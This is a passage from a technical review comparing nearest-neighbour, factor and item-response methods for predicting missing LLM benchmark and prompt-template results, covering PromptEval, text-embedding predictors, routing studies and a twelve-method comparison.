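For K = L = 10, the noise variance of the doubly robust estimate is 0.21σ², compared with 0.10σ² for row neighbours and about 0.01σ² for two-sided neighbours. Two-sided averaging is therefore better when noise is the main problem, and the doubly robust estimate is better when the neighbours are poor matches. Chin and colleagues introduce AutoNN, which adapts to the noise level by taking a weighted average of the two-sided and doubly robust estimates. Missing cells further increase the variance of the doubly robust estimate, because each term in its average needs three known results.

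The exactness for additive tables depends on the scale. A Rasch model is additive in log-odds, but evaluators record zeros and ones, whose averages are probabilities. In the three-by-three table, the same calculation with probabilities gives 0.27 + 0.27 − 0.50 = 0.04, although the true probability is 0.12. With single results, one term can equal −1 or 2. Evaluators can first convert averages over many questions to log-odds, but a single 0 or 1 has no finite log-odds.

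Dwivedi and colleagues tested the doubly robust method on simulated tables with four factors and half of the cells known. It was more accurate than row neighbours, column neighbours and universal singular value thresholding (USVT), a factorisation method that drops the small components of a table. This held both when the true values were products of factors and when a sigmoid converted the products to probabilities. But the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.001, whereas a single answer with a 70% chance of being right has a standard deviation of 0.46. The simulations therefore test how well the method handles imperfect neighbours but provide little evidence about how it handles noise. The proof requires the cells used to choose the neighbours to be separate from those being averaged, but in the simulations the errors were lower without this split.

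### How many neighbours, and with what weights

Averaging over K rows reduces the noise variance to σ²/K, but a larger K brings in rows that are further away. Evaluators usually hide some known cells and choose the threshold for including rows that best predicts them. Theory is a poor substitute for this test. For example, one result from Lee and colleagues uses $K=\tfrac18(mp)^{1/3}$ neighbours, where m is the number of rows and p is the fraction of cells known, which gives 1.7 neighbours for 5,055 models with half of the cells known.

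Sadhukhan, Paul and Dwivedi's adaptive method calculates a weight for each row instead. Let $\hat\rho_k$ be row k's distance from the target after subtracting the noise term 2σ². The weights $w_k$ must be zero or more and add up to 1, and they minimise

$$\frac{c}{2}\sum_k w_k^2+\sum_k w_k\hat\rho_k,\qquad c=4\sigma^2\log(2m/\delta),$$

where m is here the number of columns and δ the accepted chance that the error bound fails. The first sum penalises reliance on a few noisy rows, and the second penalises distant ones. The solution gives K rows the weights

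$$w_k=\frac1K-\frac{\hat\rho_k-\bar\rho}{c},$$

with $\bar\rho$ as their average distance, and all other rows zero. The value of K also comes out of the calculation, because the algorithm drops any row whose weight would be negative.

Suppose four rows have distances of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Their weights depend on the noise as follows:

| c | Distance 0 | Distance 0.1 | Distance 0.2 | Distance 0.9 |
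|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

With little noise the method copies the nearest row, and with a lot of noise it averages all four almost equally.

The noise variance is usually unknown, so the algorithm first estimates it as a tenth of the variance of the whole table. It fills the table, takes the average squared difference between the known results and their filled-in values as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. In simulations with equal noise in every cell, this was as accurate as a version given the true variance. Sadhukhan and colleagues also prove that their upper bound on the error is never larger than the corresponding bound for equal weights with the best possible threshold. This does not guarantee that the error itself is smaller, although they describe it as a guarantee of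 lower error.

### The trouble with zeros and ones

The noise in right-or-wrong results differs between cells because a cell with correctness probability p has a noise variance of p(1−p), which is 0.21 at 70% and 0.16 at 80%. This difference can change which row looks nearest.

Suppose the target row has a 70% chance of a right answer on every question. For another row with probability q, the squared difference between two results is 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree, so its expected value is the chance of disagreement,

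$$0.7(1-q)+0.3q.$$

If the target row has q = 0.7, another row with the same q disagrees with it 42% of the time. A row with q = 0.8 disagrees 38% of the time, and a row that is always right disagrees 30% of the time. Whenever the target's accuracy is above 50%, the chance of disagreement falls as the other row's accuracy rises. An evaluator who uses the raw distance will therefore tend to copy from rows that are more accurate than the target, or less accurate if the target is below 50%. With 250 shared questions, the row with q = 0.8 would be closer to the target by this measure than the row with q = 0.7 about 85% of the time.

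Subtracting the same 2σ² from every distance has no effect, because it leaves their order unchanged. Using the variance of the differences does not help either, since it is 0.42 for the identical row and 0.37 for the row at 80%. The version by Lee and colleagues corrects the estimate in this example by subtracting the average difference of 0.1, so results copied from the row at 80% average 0.7, as they should. They acknowledge that their assumption of equal noise is restrictive and that the theory behind USVT does not need it.

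The perfect row, which has the smallest raw distance, is the best of the three sources for guessing a single missing answer. Copying one result from it is right 70% of the time, compared with 62% for the row at 80% and 58% for the identical row. But using the perfect row to estimate the probability of a correct answer, or the incomplete row's accuracy, would give a figure 30 points too high.

Repeated runs allow a proper correction. Two runs of the target row differ on 42% of the questions, and two runs of the row at 80% differ on 32%. Subtracting their average, 0.37, from the difference between the two rows, 0.38, leaves 0.01, which is the square of the true gap of 0.1. The same calculation gives zero for the identical row.

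If each question was run only once, an evaluator can average over groups of questions before comparing rows. When each column is the average over 250 questions, the expected squared difference is 0.0017 for the identical row and 0.0115 for the row at 80%, so the identical row is correctly ranked as nearer. However, averaging hides any interaction within a group, which may have been the reason for using neighbours instead of an additive model.

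Greedy decoding removes the problem for rows whose answers are always identical. The problem remains for rows that share the same factors but deviate from them in different cells. These deviations act like noise in the distance, even though they would recur on every run.

### Matching whole distributions

A cell can also hold many measurements, such as a model's accuracy on one subject under each of 100 templates. *Distributional Matrix Completion via Nearest Neighbors in the Wasserstein Space* (2024) notes that rank and singular values have no clear equivalent when each cell is a probability distribution. Neighbour methods need only a distance between distributions and a way to average them.

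That paper uses the Wasserstein distance. When two cells have the same number of measurements, this distance is the average squared difference between their sorted values, paired in order. To combine several neighbours, the method sorts each neighbour's list and averages the lowest values, then the second-lowest, and so on.

*Learning Counterfactual Distributions via Kernel Nearest Neighbors* (2024) uses a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that is large when two measurements are similar. The squared distance between distributions P and Q, known as the maximum mean discrepancy, is

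$$E\,k(x,x')+E\,k(y,y')-2E\,k(x,y),$$

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ from Q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. The matching average simply pools the neighbours' measurements.

The choice of average affects the spread. Suppose one neighbour has accuracies of 50% and 60% and another has 70% and 80%. The kernel version pools all four values, while the Wasserstein version returns 60% and 70%. If the neighbours differ only in overall level, pooling makes the distribution too wide, so the 5% and 95% quantiles are too far apart. Pooling can be better when the distribution has separate peaks. In a health example from Chin and colleagues, a participant was mostly inactive with occasional bursts of walking, and the kernel version reproduced both peaks while the Wasserstein version did not.

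Each cell needs enough measurements to approximate its distribution. In the kernel paper, the squared discrepancy between n measurements and the true distribution is at most $(2+4\log(1/\delta))/n$ times the kernel's maximum, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 measurements, a maximum of 1 and a δ of 5%, the bound is 0.14.

Matching whole distributions instead of averages is useful only if the measurements can take more than two values. The average of a set of zeros and ones fully describes its distribution, so in that case matching distributions is the same as matching averages. The Wasserstein average, which averages sorted lists, can even produce impossible values. If half of one neighbour's answers and 70% of another's are right, it gives some answers a value of 0.5, although each answer can only be 0 or 1.

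Treating the measurements as an unordered collection also discards which template produced each score. Two models can have the same distribution of scores even if the best templates for one are the worst for the other. This doesn't harm estimates of the median or other quantiles, but you can't tell from the filled cell which template to use. The doubly robust correction can't be applied directly here because, as Chin and colleagues point out, there is no clear way to subtract one distribution from another.

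### Error rates for neighbours and factors

The cost of extra factors also appears in how fast the error falls as the table grows. Take a table with n rows and n columns, a constant fraction of them known, and d factors spread evenly over a cube. Within a radius η there are about $n\eta^d$ neighbours, up to a constant. Their squared gap from the target is of order η², and averaging leaves a noise variance of order $\sigma^2/(n\eta^d)$. The two are equal when η is of order $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, which gives row neighbours a squared error of order

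$$n^{-2/(d+2)}.$$

A factor model of the correct rank does better. The approximation in the previous section implies that the model's estimation error falls in proportion to 1/n, however many factors there are.

The table below shows how much each method's squared error falls when the numbers of rows and columns both grow tenfold, ignoring logarithmic terms.

| Method | One factor | Two factors | Four factors | Eight factors |
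|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row neighbours | 4.6 times | 3.2 times | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |
| Two-sided | 10 times | 4.6 times | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| Doubly robust | 6.3 times | 4.6 times | 3.2 times | 2.2 times |
| Factor model of the correct rank | 10 times | 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |

The doubly robust rate is faster than the two-sided rate only when there are more than two factors, although Sadhukhan and colleagues describe it as better. The two rates are equal with two factors, and the two-sided rate is faster with one. The two-sided figures are also for the average over all cells, whereas the doubly robust figures are for single cells. For a single cell, the two-sided guarantee with four factors improves only 1.4 times when the table has ten times as many rows and columns. The doubly robust rate needs stronger conditions, and Dwivedi, Chin and colleagues derive it for products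 of factors, which is the case where a factor model is correct.

The number of known cells required follows a similar pattern. According to Lee and colleagues, factorisation can complete an n-by-n table of exact rank r from about $rn\log n$ cells, while their proof for neighbours requires somewhat more than $n^{3/2}$. For n = 1,000 and r = 4, these expressions give about 28,000 and 32,000 of the million cells, though both omit unknown constants. The difference grows with n, and at n = 100,000 the figures are about 4.6 million and 32 million.

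The case for nearest neighbours is stronger when a few factors determine the results through an unknown curve, which can raise the table's rank. With $d$ factors, the guarantee for the low-rank method USVT requires about $n^{2(d+1)/(d+2)}$ cells. For n = 1,000, that is 100,000 cells with four factors and 316,000 with ten, while the guarantee for neighbours requires about 32,000 in both cases. Meeting that requirement ensures only that the error approaches zero as the table grows, and it does so more slowly when there are more factors. Sadhukhan, Paul and Dwivedi (2024) prove that no method's average error can shrink faster than that of two-sided neighbours when all we know is that similar factors give similar values. This holds even for a method that is given the factors, as long as the numbers of rows and columns are not too unequal.

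An extreme example is the 100-by-100 table of rank 100 from the second section, in which each row has one more right answer than the row before. Adjacent rows differ in a single cell, so copying from the next row is right in 99 cells out of 100, whereas the closest table of rank 5 has a typical error of 14 percentage points. Neighbours are therefore better here than a low-rank fit to the raw results. They have no advantage over a model with the right curve, because a Rasch model with very large effects also reproduces the table almost perfectly.

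The published simulations do not settle this last comparison. In the two-sided paper, each row had one hidden number u and each column one hidden number v, and the true value was $|u+v|^{0.75}$ with the sign of u + v. Two-sided neighbours had the lowest error of the practical methods in all tables with at least 100 rows and columns, while USVT and Soft-Impute improved little or not at all with size. In the main simulation of the adaptive method, Sadhukhan and colleagues used an exponent of 1 and added two such terms, so each true value was a row effect plus a column effect and the table had rank 2. Two factors could therefore represent every cell exactly, yet with 35% of the cells missing, USVT's error hardly fell as the table grew. This poor result is a weakness of USVT, not of factor models in general, and an additive model would have been much harder to beat.

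## When do descriptions of prompts and questions predict better than neighbours?

Nearest-neighbour methods compare two rows on the questions for which both have results. When an evaluator tests one model with many templates on a small budget, most pairs of templates have no such questions, so features of the templates' text predict better. For a template or question with no results at all, text features are the only guide. But if the features miss something important, more data will not correct the error.

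### How many questions two templates share

Suppose one language model's table has 100 templates and 100 questions, and the budget is 200 runs, or two per template. If the evaluator picks each template's questions at random, two templates share 2 × 2/100 = 0.04 questions on average. PromptEval's balanced sampling gives each question to exactly two templates, which makes 100 matches among 4,950 pairs of templates and lowers the average to about 0.02.

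Each template therefore shares a question with at most two others. Each of those templates has a result on only one further question, so row neighbours can fill at most two of the template's 98 missing cells. Column neighbours have the same problem, because each question has only two results. The two-sided and doubly robust versions use the same distances.

With 1,600 runs, each template has 16 results, and two templates share an average of 2.56 questions under random sampling or 2.42 under balanced sampling. If they share two questions, the distance between them can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If every answer has a 60% chance of being right, two templates agree on both questions 27% of the time by chance. About four of the 16 templates with a result on the missing question will therefore look identical to the target, whether or not they resemble it. For two templates to share 25 questions, each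 would need about 50 results, or 5,000 runs in total.

### PromptEval's experiments

Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on complete tables, so they could compare its estimates with the true accuracies. They used their own MMLU results and results from earlier work on BIG-bench Hard and LMentry. BIG-bench Hard contains tasks on which language models had scored below the average person. LMentry contains elementary language tasks, such as deciding whether all the words in a list belong to a category.

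| Benchmark | Tasks | Questions per task | Templates | Models | Cells covered by 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57 | about 250 on average | 100 | 15 | 0.88% |
| BIG-bench Hard | 15 | 100 | 136–188 | 11 | 1.15% |
| LMentry | 10 | 26–100 | 226–259 | 16 | roughly 1–3% |

For every task and model, they drew 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 runs by balanced sampling, with five random draws at each budget. They compared five estimators:

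- The sample average uses only a template's own results.
- The plain Rasch model gives each template a separate effect.
- The discrete version computes template effects from features such as the numbers of line breaks, colons and capitalised words.
- The pre-trained version uses a text embedding compressed to 25 numbers.
- The fine-tuned version uses 25 numbers from BERT, an older language model that the team trained to predict right and wrong answers.

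The measure of error was the Wasserstein distance between the estimated and true distributions of accuracy,

$$W_1=\frac1I\sum_{i=1}^{I}\big|S_{(i)}-\hat S_{(i)}\big|,$$

where $S_{(i)}$ is the i-th lowest true accuracy and $\hat S_{(i)}$ the i-th lowest estimate.

The plain Rasch model clearly beat sample averages, and adding covariates generally helped further. Pre-trained embeddings worked on all three benchmarks, but the discrete features did poorly on LMentry. One likely reason is that counts of punctuation and capitals capture little of how an instruction is worded. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same counts worked on BIG-bench Hard, whose templates come from the same researchers. On MMLU, the features matched the details the team had varied to build the templates, such as separators and spacing.

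Fine-tuning brought some further improvement, for example for extreme quantiles and small budgets on MMLU. Polo and colleagues trained BERT on half of the models and tested it on the other half. This can work even though models disagree about which templates are best, because PromptEval estimates new coefficients for each model. The same features need to matter for the new model, but their effects can be reversed. Fine-tuning required complete results from the training models and about 420 hours of computing, including the search for good settings, so Polo and colleagues recommend pre-trained embeddings in most cases.

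The advantage over sample averages shrank with only a fifth of the templates (20 for MMLU). At 200 runs, each template gets ten runs instead of two. For a template with 60% accuracy, the standard error of the sample average falls from 35 points to 15, so a model has less error to reduce.

Polo and colleagues also used PromptEval to help find the best template. They combined it with an algorithm that drops the weakest templates each round, and compared this combination with an existing method that predicts each template's performance from the same covariates. PromptEval's final choice was closer to the best template with every type of covariate, including one-hot vectors, which contain no information about the text. In the test with GPT-4o-mini as a judge, PromptEval used about 2% of the 80,500 gradings and estimated the distribution of scores much more accurately than sample averages did.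 The ranking of the four judged models changed under 36% of the grading templates.

None of the models in these experiments is newer than 2024, so the size of the errors may differ for current models, but the overlap calculation does not depend on the model.

### Fewer coefficients to estimate

For 100 templates and 100 questions, the plain Rasch model has 199 free parameters. If 25 embedding coefficients replace the 100 template effects, the model has about 125. With 200 runs, this raises the number of runs per parameter from about one to 1.6.

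The saving in parameters is greatest when templates outnumber questions. An LMentry task with 250 templates and 50 questions needs 299 parameters in the plain Rasch model but only 75 with embeddings. With 20 templates there is no saving, because 25 coefficients can usually fit any set of 20 template effects. Embeddings don't reduce the number of question difficulties, which fits Polo and colleagues' finding that the MMLU subjects with the largest errors had many more questions than the others.

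Question embeddings would further reduce the number of parameters, but they did not help PromptEval, probably because tasks with 100 or 250 similar questions provide little data for learning what makes a question hard. Embeddings give better results on larger collections of questions.

### Templates and questions with no results

On LMentry, 200 runs are not enough to test every template once, so between 26 and 59 templates have no results. These templates have no sample average, and the plain Rasch model has no data for estimating their effects. A model with covariates can still predict their accuracy from coefficients estimated on the other templates.

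*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) does the same for questions, using results from 172 language models on 217,268 questions in 22 datasets. The language model Llama-3-8B converts each question, together with a short description of its dataset, into 4,096 numbers, and a weighted sum of these numbers gives the question's difficulty. An algorithm finds the weights by repeatedly averaging over the models' possible abilities and adjusting the weights to make the recorded answers more probable. The same weights can then be used to estimate the difficulty of a new question before any model has answered it.

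The predicted difficulties fitted the results about as well as difficulties estimated separately for each question. This is probably partly because some datasets are harder than others, and a question's text shows which dataset it belongs to. Within a single MMLU subject, these differences can't help embeddings predict difficulty.

Truong and colleagues also predicted the ability of new models from the computation used to train them. With $C_i$ as the number of training operations, they set

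$$\theta_i=\kappa_0+\kappa_1\log C_i$$

and estimated the two coefficients from 67 models. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.82 on data left out of the fitting and 0.84 on the data used for it. This is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems, because Truong and colleagues found that much of the AUC in their tables comes from question difficulty. Even a poor estimate of a model's ability would leave most of the easy questions ranked above the hard ones.

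### Combining text with hidden factors

If an additive model predicts only difficulty from text, a new question changes every model's log-odds by the same amount. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, allow the change to differ between models:

$$M_{ij}=\alpha_i+u_i^\top\phi(e_j).$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the general level of model i, $u_i$ is its list of hidden factors, and $e_j$ is the embedding of question j. A small neural network φ converts the embedding into the question's factors, so the hybrid, unlike an ordinary factor model, can make predictions for a new question. A new model still has to answer some questions before the algorithm can estimate its factors.

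*JE-IRT* (2025) similarly represents each model and each question by a vector, and computes the question's vector from its content. A model's ability on a question is the length of the model's vector along the question's direction. For example, a model with the vector (3, 1) has an ability of 3 on a question in the direction (1, 0) and 1 on a question in the direction (0, 1).

Shang and colleagues fitted their model to 11 of the datasets that Truong and colleagues had used, and tested it on questions left out of the fitting. They calculated one AUC for each question, which measures how well the predictions rank the language models, and one for each language model, which measures how well the predictions rank the questions. Both were high within a dataset. The hybrid ranked language models better than an additive model that also used text.

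That comparison directly tests for interactions. An additive model ranks the language models in the same order on every question, so a method can do better only if it predicts how the order changes. But the result is suggestive, not conclusive, because Shang and colleagues report the 90th percentile of the AUCs instead of the average. If a method's predictions vary more from question to question, its AUCs can spread out in both directions, which raises the 90th percentile even if the average stays the same.

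Predictions for a different dataset were much worse. The ranking of language models carried over to some extent, since models that do well on one dataset often do well on another, but the ranking of questions did not, and the AUCs were close to 0.5. These figures were also 90th percentiles, so nine out of ten language models had lower AUCs. A mapping from text to difficulty that works within one dataset can thus be useless for a new benchmark.

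*Beyond Scores* (2026) reports better transfer, with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.81 between benchmarks and above 0.81 within them. Its method describes each question by the abilities needed to answer it and gives every new question the same default difficulty. However, its three benchmarks (MATH500 and the mathematics parts of MMLU and MMLU-Pro) all test mathematics, so the shift between them was much smaller than in Shang and colleagues' experiment.

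The type of description also matters. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of a field. Most of the scales run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. Predictions based on these ratings were more accurate than those from embeddings or a fine-tuned language model, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. A rating for logical reasoning means the same thing in every benchmark, whereas an embedding also reflects topic and style, whose relation to difficulty can change.

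The same kind of hybrid could model interactions between templates and questions. With 25 features for each template and 25 for each question, an unrestricted interaction would have 625 coefficients, and a single hidden factor would reduce this to 49. Adding 49 coefficients is too many for 200 runs but may be feasible with 1,600.

### When the features miss something

Suppose two templates have identical covariates, and so the same fitted effect, but one has a true effect of 0.5 and the other −0.5. If the fitted effect is 0, the model predicts a 50% chance of a correct answer on a question of medium difficulty, where the true probabilities are 62% and 38%. More runs will make the estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to either true effect.

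The plain Rasch model does not have this bias, but its estimates are noisier. If the difficulties are known and the probabilities are near 50%, the estimated effect of a template with n runs has a variance of about 4/n. Let τ be the standard deviation of the part of the template effects that the features miss. If the features' coefficients are well estimated, estimating each template's effect separately is more accurate than predicting it from the features when 4/n is below τ². For τ = 0.5, this takes more than 16 runs per template. For τ = 0.1, which moves a 50% chance by only 2.5 percentage points, it takes more than 400 runs, and a typical MMLU subject has fewer questions than that. Features can therefore be the better choice at any practical number of runs if the effects they miss are small.

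An evaluator does not have to choose between the two. Educational researchers add an error term to the linear logistic test model, which otherwise computes difficulty from features alone. As Kim and Wilson (2020) explain in *Polytomous Item Explanatory IRT Models with Random Item Effects*, the term makes up for the gap between the difficulty predicted from features and the one estimated freely. For templates, the same idea gives

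$$\theta_i=\psi^\top x_i+\varepsilon_i,\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim N(0,\tau^2).$$

The best estimate is then approximately a weighted average of the prediction from the features and the template's own estimate, which gets the weight

$$w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+4/n}.$$

For τ = 0.5, the weight is 11% with two runs, 50% with 16 and 80% with 64. PromptEval has no such term, and it keeps too few recorded results to make up for the omission.

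Missing features also make the estimated 5% and 95% quantiles lie too close to the median. If the covariates explain half of the variance in template effects, the predicted effects have only 71% of the true standard deviation, even with unlimited data.

*Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar principle to questions. Its method uses text embeddings to make a first guess at which abilities each question requires. This guess serves as a prior, which the answers can override, and the algorithm estimates the required abilities and the other parameters together. The text affects the estimates most for questions with few results.

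### Neighbours found by their text

Nearest-neighbour methods can also use descriptions by finding questions with similar embeddings rather than similar results. A new question then needs no results of its own. Researchers have tested this mainly for routing, which means choosing a language model for each question a user asks.

Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, predicts a model's score on a new question from its average score on the 100 most similar questions. Li scored how well each method balanced quality and cost on a scale up to 100. Choosing models at random averaged 40.35 and choosing perfectly averaged 64.91. The neighbours scored 52.68, which beat many of the complex methods, including a neural network (51.71), but not the simplest alternative, linear regression on the embedding (53.14).

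Li also trained each method on one dataset and tested it on others:

| Method | Same dataset | Other datasets | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 text neighbours | 76.54 | 73.91 | 2.63 |
| Linear regression | 77.03 | 73.70 | 3.33 |
| Text combined with hidden factors (linear) | 76.63 | 69.96 | 6.67 |

Performance fell least for the nearest-neighbour method, though it was still only 0.2 points better than linear regression in the end. It fell most for the linear method with hidden factors, which is consistent with the poor transfer that Shang and colleagues found.

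Text neighbours work if questions with similar embeddings suit similar models. To check this, Li grouped pairs of questions by the distance between their embeddings and calculated how well the models' scores on the two questions agreed. The correlation between distance and agreement was −0.815 on one dataset and −0.875 on another. These figures overstate how useful a single neighbour is, because averaging within groups removes most of the variation between individual pairs. The results with fewer neighbours suggest the same, since using 10 instead of 100 lowered the average score to 49.23, and the score on one set of models was below random choice.

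Li's theory shows why close neighbours can be hard to find. The required number of training questions is proportional to $1/\delta^d$, where δ is the distance within which neighbours must lie and d is the number of dimensions in which the embeddings actually vary. Li estimated d at between 2 and 28. Halving δ multiplies the required number of questions by 4 when d is 2 and by about 268 million when d is 28.

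*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. Text neighbours had the second-highest average accuracy, 76.95%, just behind the best method's 77.01%. Two methods based on item response theory reached 73.6% and 72.4%. But the best method on each benchmark scored 10.6 to 29.4 points lower than a perfect choice of model for every question would have.

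Most of that gap came from questions that few models answered correctly, where the routers still favoured the models that were strongest overall. Most of the gap remained when Lu and colleagues used the majority result of ten answers, so run-to-run noise explains little of it. Ten times more training data, larger embedding models and fine-tuning together raised the accuracy of eight methods by only 1.24 points on average. A router has to predict interactions to do better than always choosing the strongest model. The text of a question therefore seems to contain much less usable information about interactions than about difficulty.

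Similar templates are not necessarily good neighbours either. Polo and colleagues counted the features on which pairs of MMLU templates differed and compared that count with the gap in accuracy. They found no significant correlation, although for two of the three models, similar templates seemed to have somewhat smaller gaps. A regression on the same features can still predict well, because it can give a large weight to the feature that matters and almost none to the rest. For Gemma-7B-it and Mistral-7B, for instance, the top-ranked templates contained many commas. A simple count of differences gives commas the same weight as any other feature, so it can pair a good template with a bad one that differs only in its commas.

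## Which methods have filled in missing results best in direct comparisons?

A model with additive effects and two hidden factors has predicted missing cells in tables of benchmark scores more accurately than simple nearest neighbours. No published study seems to compare nearest neighbours with an extended Rasch model on tables of prompt templates and questions. Only one of the four main comparisons on language models' results includes additive, low-rank and nearest-neighbour methods together.

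### Neighbours on PromptEval's data

Chin and colleagues tested nearest neighbours on the MMLU results that Polo and colleagues had collected with 100 templates. The results form a table of 15 models by 57 subjects, and each cell holds 100 scores, one per template. Chin and colleagues kept each cell with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70% and filled the others with the kernel and Wasserstein methods. The row versions of these methods copied scores from other models on the same subject, and the column versions copied the same model's scores on other subjects.

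The measure of error was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This is the largest difference, at any score, between the share of templates at or below that score in the true distribution and the share in the filled-in one. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. As expected, the average distance fell as the share of known cells rose. Chin and colleagues conclude that the methods can recover a model's distribution of scores even when 30% of the cells are missing.

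That conclusion is hard to assess because the test has no low-rank, additive or Rasch baseline. An obvious baseline would predict a model's average on a subject from a model effect and a subject effect, then copy the spread between templates from the model's other subjects. Chin and colleagues did test low-rank methods on other kinds of data. For step counts and film ratings, ordinary nearest-neighbour imputation did about as well as Soft-Impute and better than USVT. But in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, a factor model with user and film effects beat both neighbour methods on a Netflix dataset, so the evidence from film ratings is also inconclusive.

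The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances also can't be compared with PromptEval's errors, which are average gaps between sorted scores. Suppose a method estimates every template's score 5 points too high. PromptEval's error is then 5 points, however much the templates' scores vary. If the scores are normally distributed, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.79 when their standard deviation is 2 points and 0.38 when it is 5 points.

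PromptEval and the neighbour methods also use different data. PromptEval estimates each model's results on each subject separately, from a few runs in that cell. The neighbour methods use results from other models and subjects, so they can fill a cell for which the evaluator has run nothing, but the cells they copy from must be complete. A complete cell takes about 25,000 runs, so these methods need more than 6 million runs even when only 30% of the cells are known. PromptEval's smallest budget is 200 runs in each of the 855 cells, or 171,000 in total, which is enough to complete only about seven cells.

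With 30% of the cells known, two models share about five subjects, and about four other models have results on the subject to be filled. Two subjects share only about one model, so the column methods have almost no data for judging similarity. With 70% of the cells known, two subjects share about seven models.

### Twelve methods on benchmark scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared 12 methods on their table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, testing each method on seven scales, including raw scores, log-odds and ranks within a benchmark. They hid half of each model's known scores, predicted them, and repeated this with different random splits. They chose any adjustable settings, such as the number of neighbours, using only the remaining scores.

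Their main measure was the median percentage error, which divides each error by the true score. A prediction of 54 for a true score of 50, for example, has an error of 8%. These are the results on the log-odds scale:

| Method | Median percentage error | Hidden cells filled |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on correlated models | 7.75% | 72% |
| Additive effects plus two factors | 7.77% | 100% |
| Regression on correlated benchmarks | 7.95% | 79% |
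| Soft-Impute with two factors | 8.49% | 100% |
| Model neighbours | 9.40% | 100% |
| Small neural network | 9.65% | 100% |
| Non-negative factors | 10.12% | 100% |
| Nuclear-norm fitting | 10.97% | 100% |
| Benchmark neighbours | 11.15% | 100% |
| Model average | 11.83% | 100% |
| Factors without separate effects | 13.07% | 100% |
| Benchmark average | 15.56% | 100% |

Nuclear-norm fitting penalises the total size of a table's components instead of fixing their number.

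The method used in BenchPress, additive effects plus two factors, had a median error of 4.6 score points, compared with 10.0 for the benchmark average. Changing the scale reduced the neighbour methods' errors only slightly. The lowest error was 9.26% for model neighbours and 10.44% for benchmark neighbours, both still well above 7.77%.

The choice of algorithm within a family mattered as much as the choice of family. The two best factor methods beat both kinds of nearest-neighbour imputation, but three other factor methods did worse than imputation from neighbouring models. The worst of these three had no separate model and benchmark effects, so its factors also had to account for the fact that some models are stronger and some benchmarks easier.

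The comparison gives the two regression methods an advantage over BenchPress, because their reported error covers only the cells they filled. They make no prediction when too few other models or benchmarks share enough scores with the target. The skipped cells have the least related data, so they are probably harder to predict. BenchPress had nearly the same median error with those cells included.

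### Were the neighbour methods at a disadvantage?

The model-neighbour method in this test picks up to ten of the nearest models, then averages the scores of those that have one on the target benchmark. The average benchmark has scores for about 20 of the 84 models. If half are hidden, about ten remain, so on average only about one of the ten nearest models has a visible score. If the scores were spread at random, about 30% of the time none of the ten would have a visible score, and the method would fall back on the benchmark average. The problem is smaller for popular benchmarks, which supply most of the test cells. Searching only among models with a score on the target benchmark, as the row version described earlier does, would avoid this problem.

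Plain averaging also ignores whether the neighbours generally score higher or lower than the target. The regression on correlated models is a kind of neighbour method too, but it fits a line from each neighbour's scores to the target's before averaging. If a neighbour consistently scores half a standard deviation higher than the target, the line corrects for that. This correction probably explains part of the gap between 9.40% and 7.75%, although the regression's lower coverage also explains some of it.

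In another experiment, Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to estimate a model's missing score from its known scores and those of five similar models that had a score on the target benchmark. With all names removed, the median error was 7.89%, close to that of BenchPress and well below that of model neighbours. This also suggests that similar models' scores contain most of the information needed, provided that the right models are chosen and their scores are combined well. With the names included, the error fell to 5.86%, but GPT-5.5 may have memorised some published scores.

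The grid also leaves out the two-sided and doubly robust methods. The doubly robust method is the more interesting omission because it corrects for differences in level and is exact for additive tables. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's results are therefore evidence against simple averages of neighbours, but not against all neighbour methods.

### How much did the factors add?

The model average in the table is an additive baseline. Standardising each benchmark brings the benchmark effects close to zero, which leaves one number per model, its average standardised score. Adding this number to the benchmark average reduces the error on the log-odds scale from 15.56% to 11.83%, and adding two factors reduces it to 7.77%.

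The second reduction seems to show that a large part of the table is not additive. But the baseline uses simple averages instead of fitting model and benchmark effects together, which causes errors when strong and weak models take different benchmarks. Suppose the log-odds are additive, and the known results are as follows:

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0 | missing |
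| Medium model | 1 | 0 |
| Strong model | missing | 1 |

On each benchmark, the better of the two tested models is one standard deviation above the mean. The strong model's average standardised score is therefore +1, which converts to a log-odds of 1 on the old benchmark, the same as the medium model's. A jointly fitted additive model would add the strong model's lead of 1 on the new benchmark to the medium model's log-odds on the old one, and correctly predict 2 for the strong model there.

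BenchPress starts from the same simple averages, so its two factors can correct errors in those averages as well as represent real interactions. Interactions therefore account for at most the gap between 11.83% and 7.77%. A properly fitted additive model might close part of that gap, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos did not test one.

A repeat of the comparison in August 2026, on a larger table with 129 models, 253 benchmarks and 4,905 known scores, produced a similar ranking of methods. BenchPress had the lowest median error of all 329 configurations, at 4.43 points. By percentage error it came sixth, slightly behind regressions that filled only about 80% of the cells. It also beat the benchmark median on tables built from two other collections of scores, with errors of 2.87 points against 4.12 on one and 2.89 against 7.00 on the other. Those two tests included no neighbour methods.

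### Single answers

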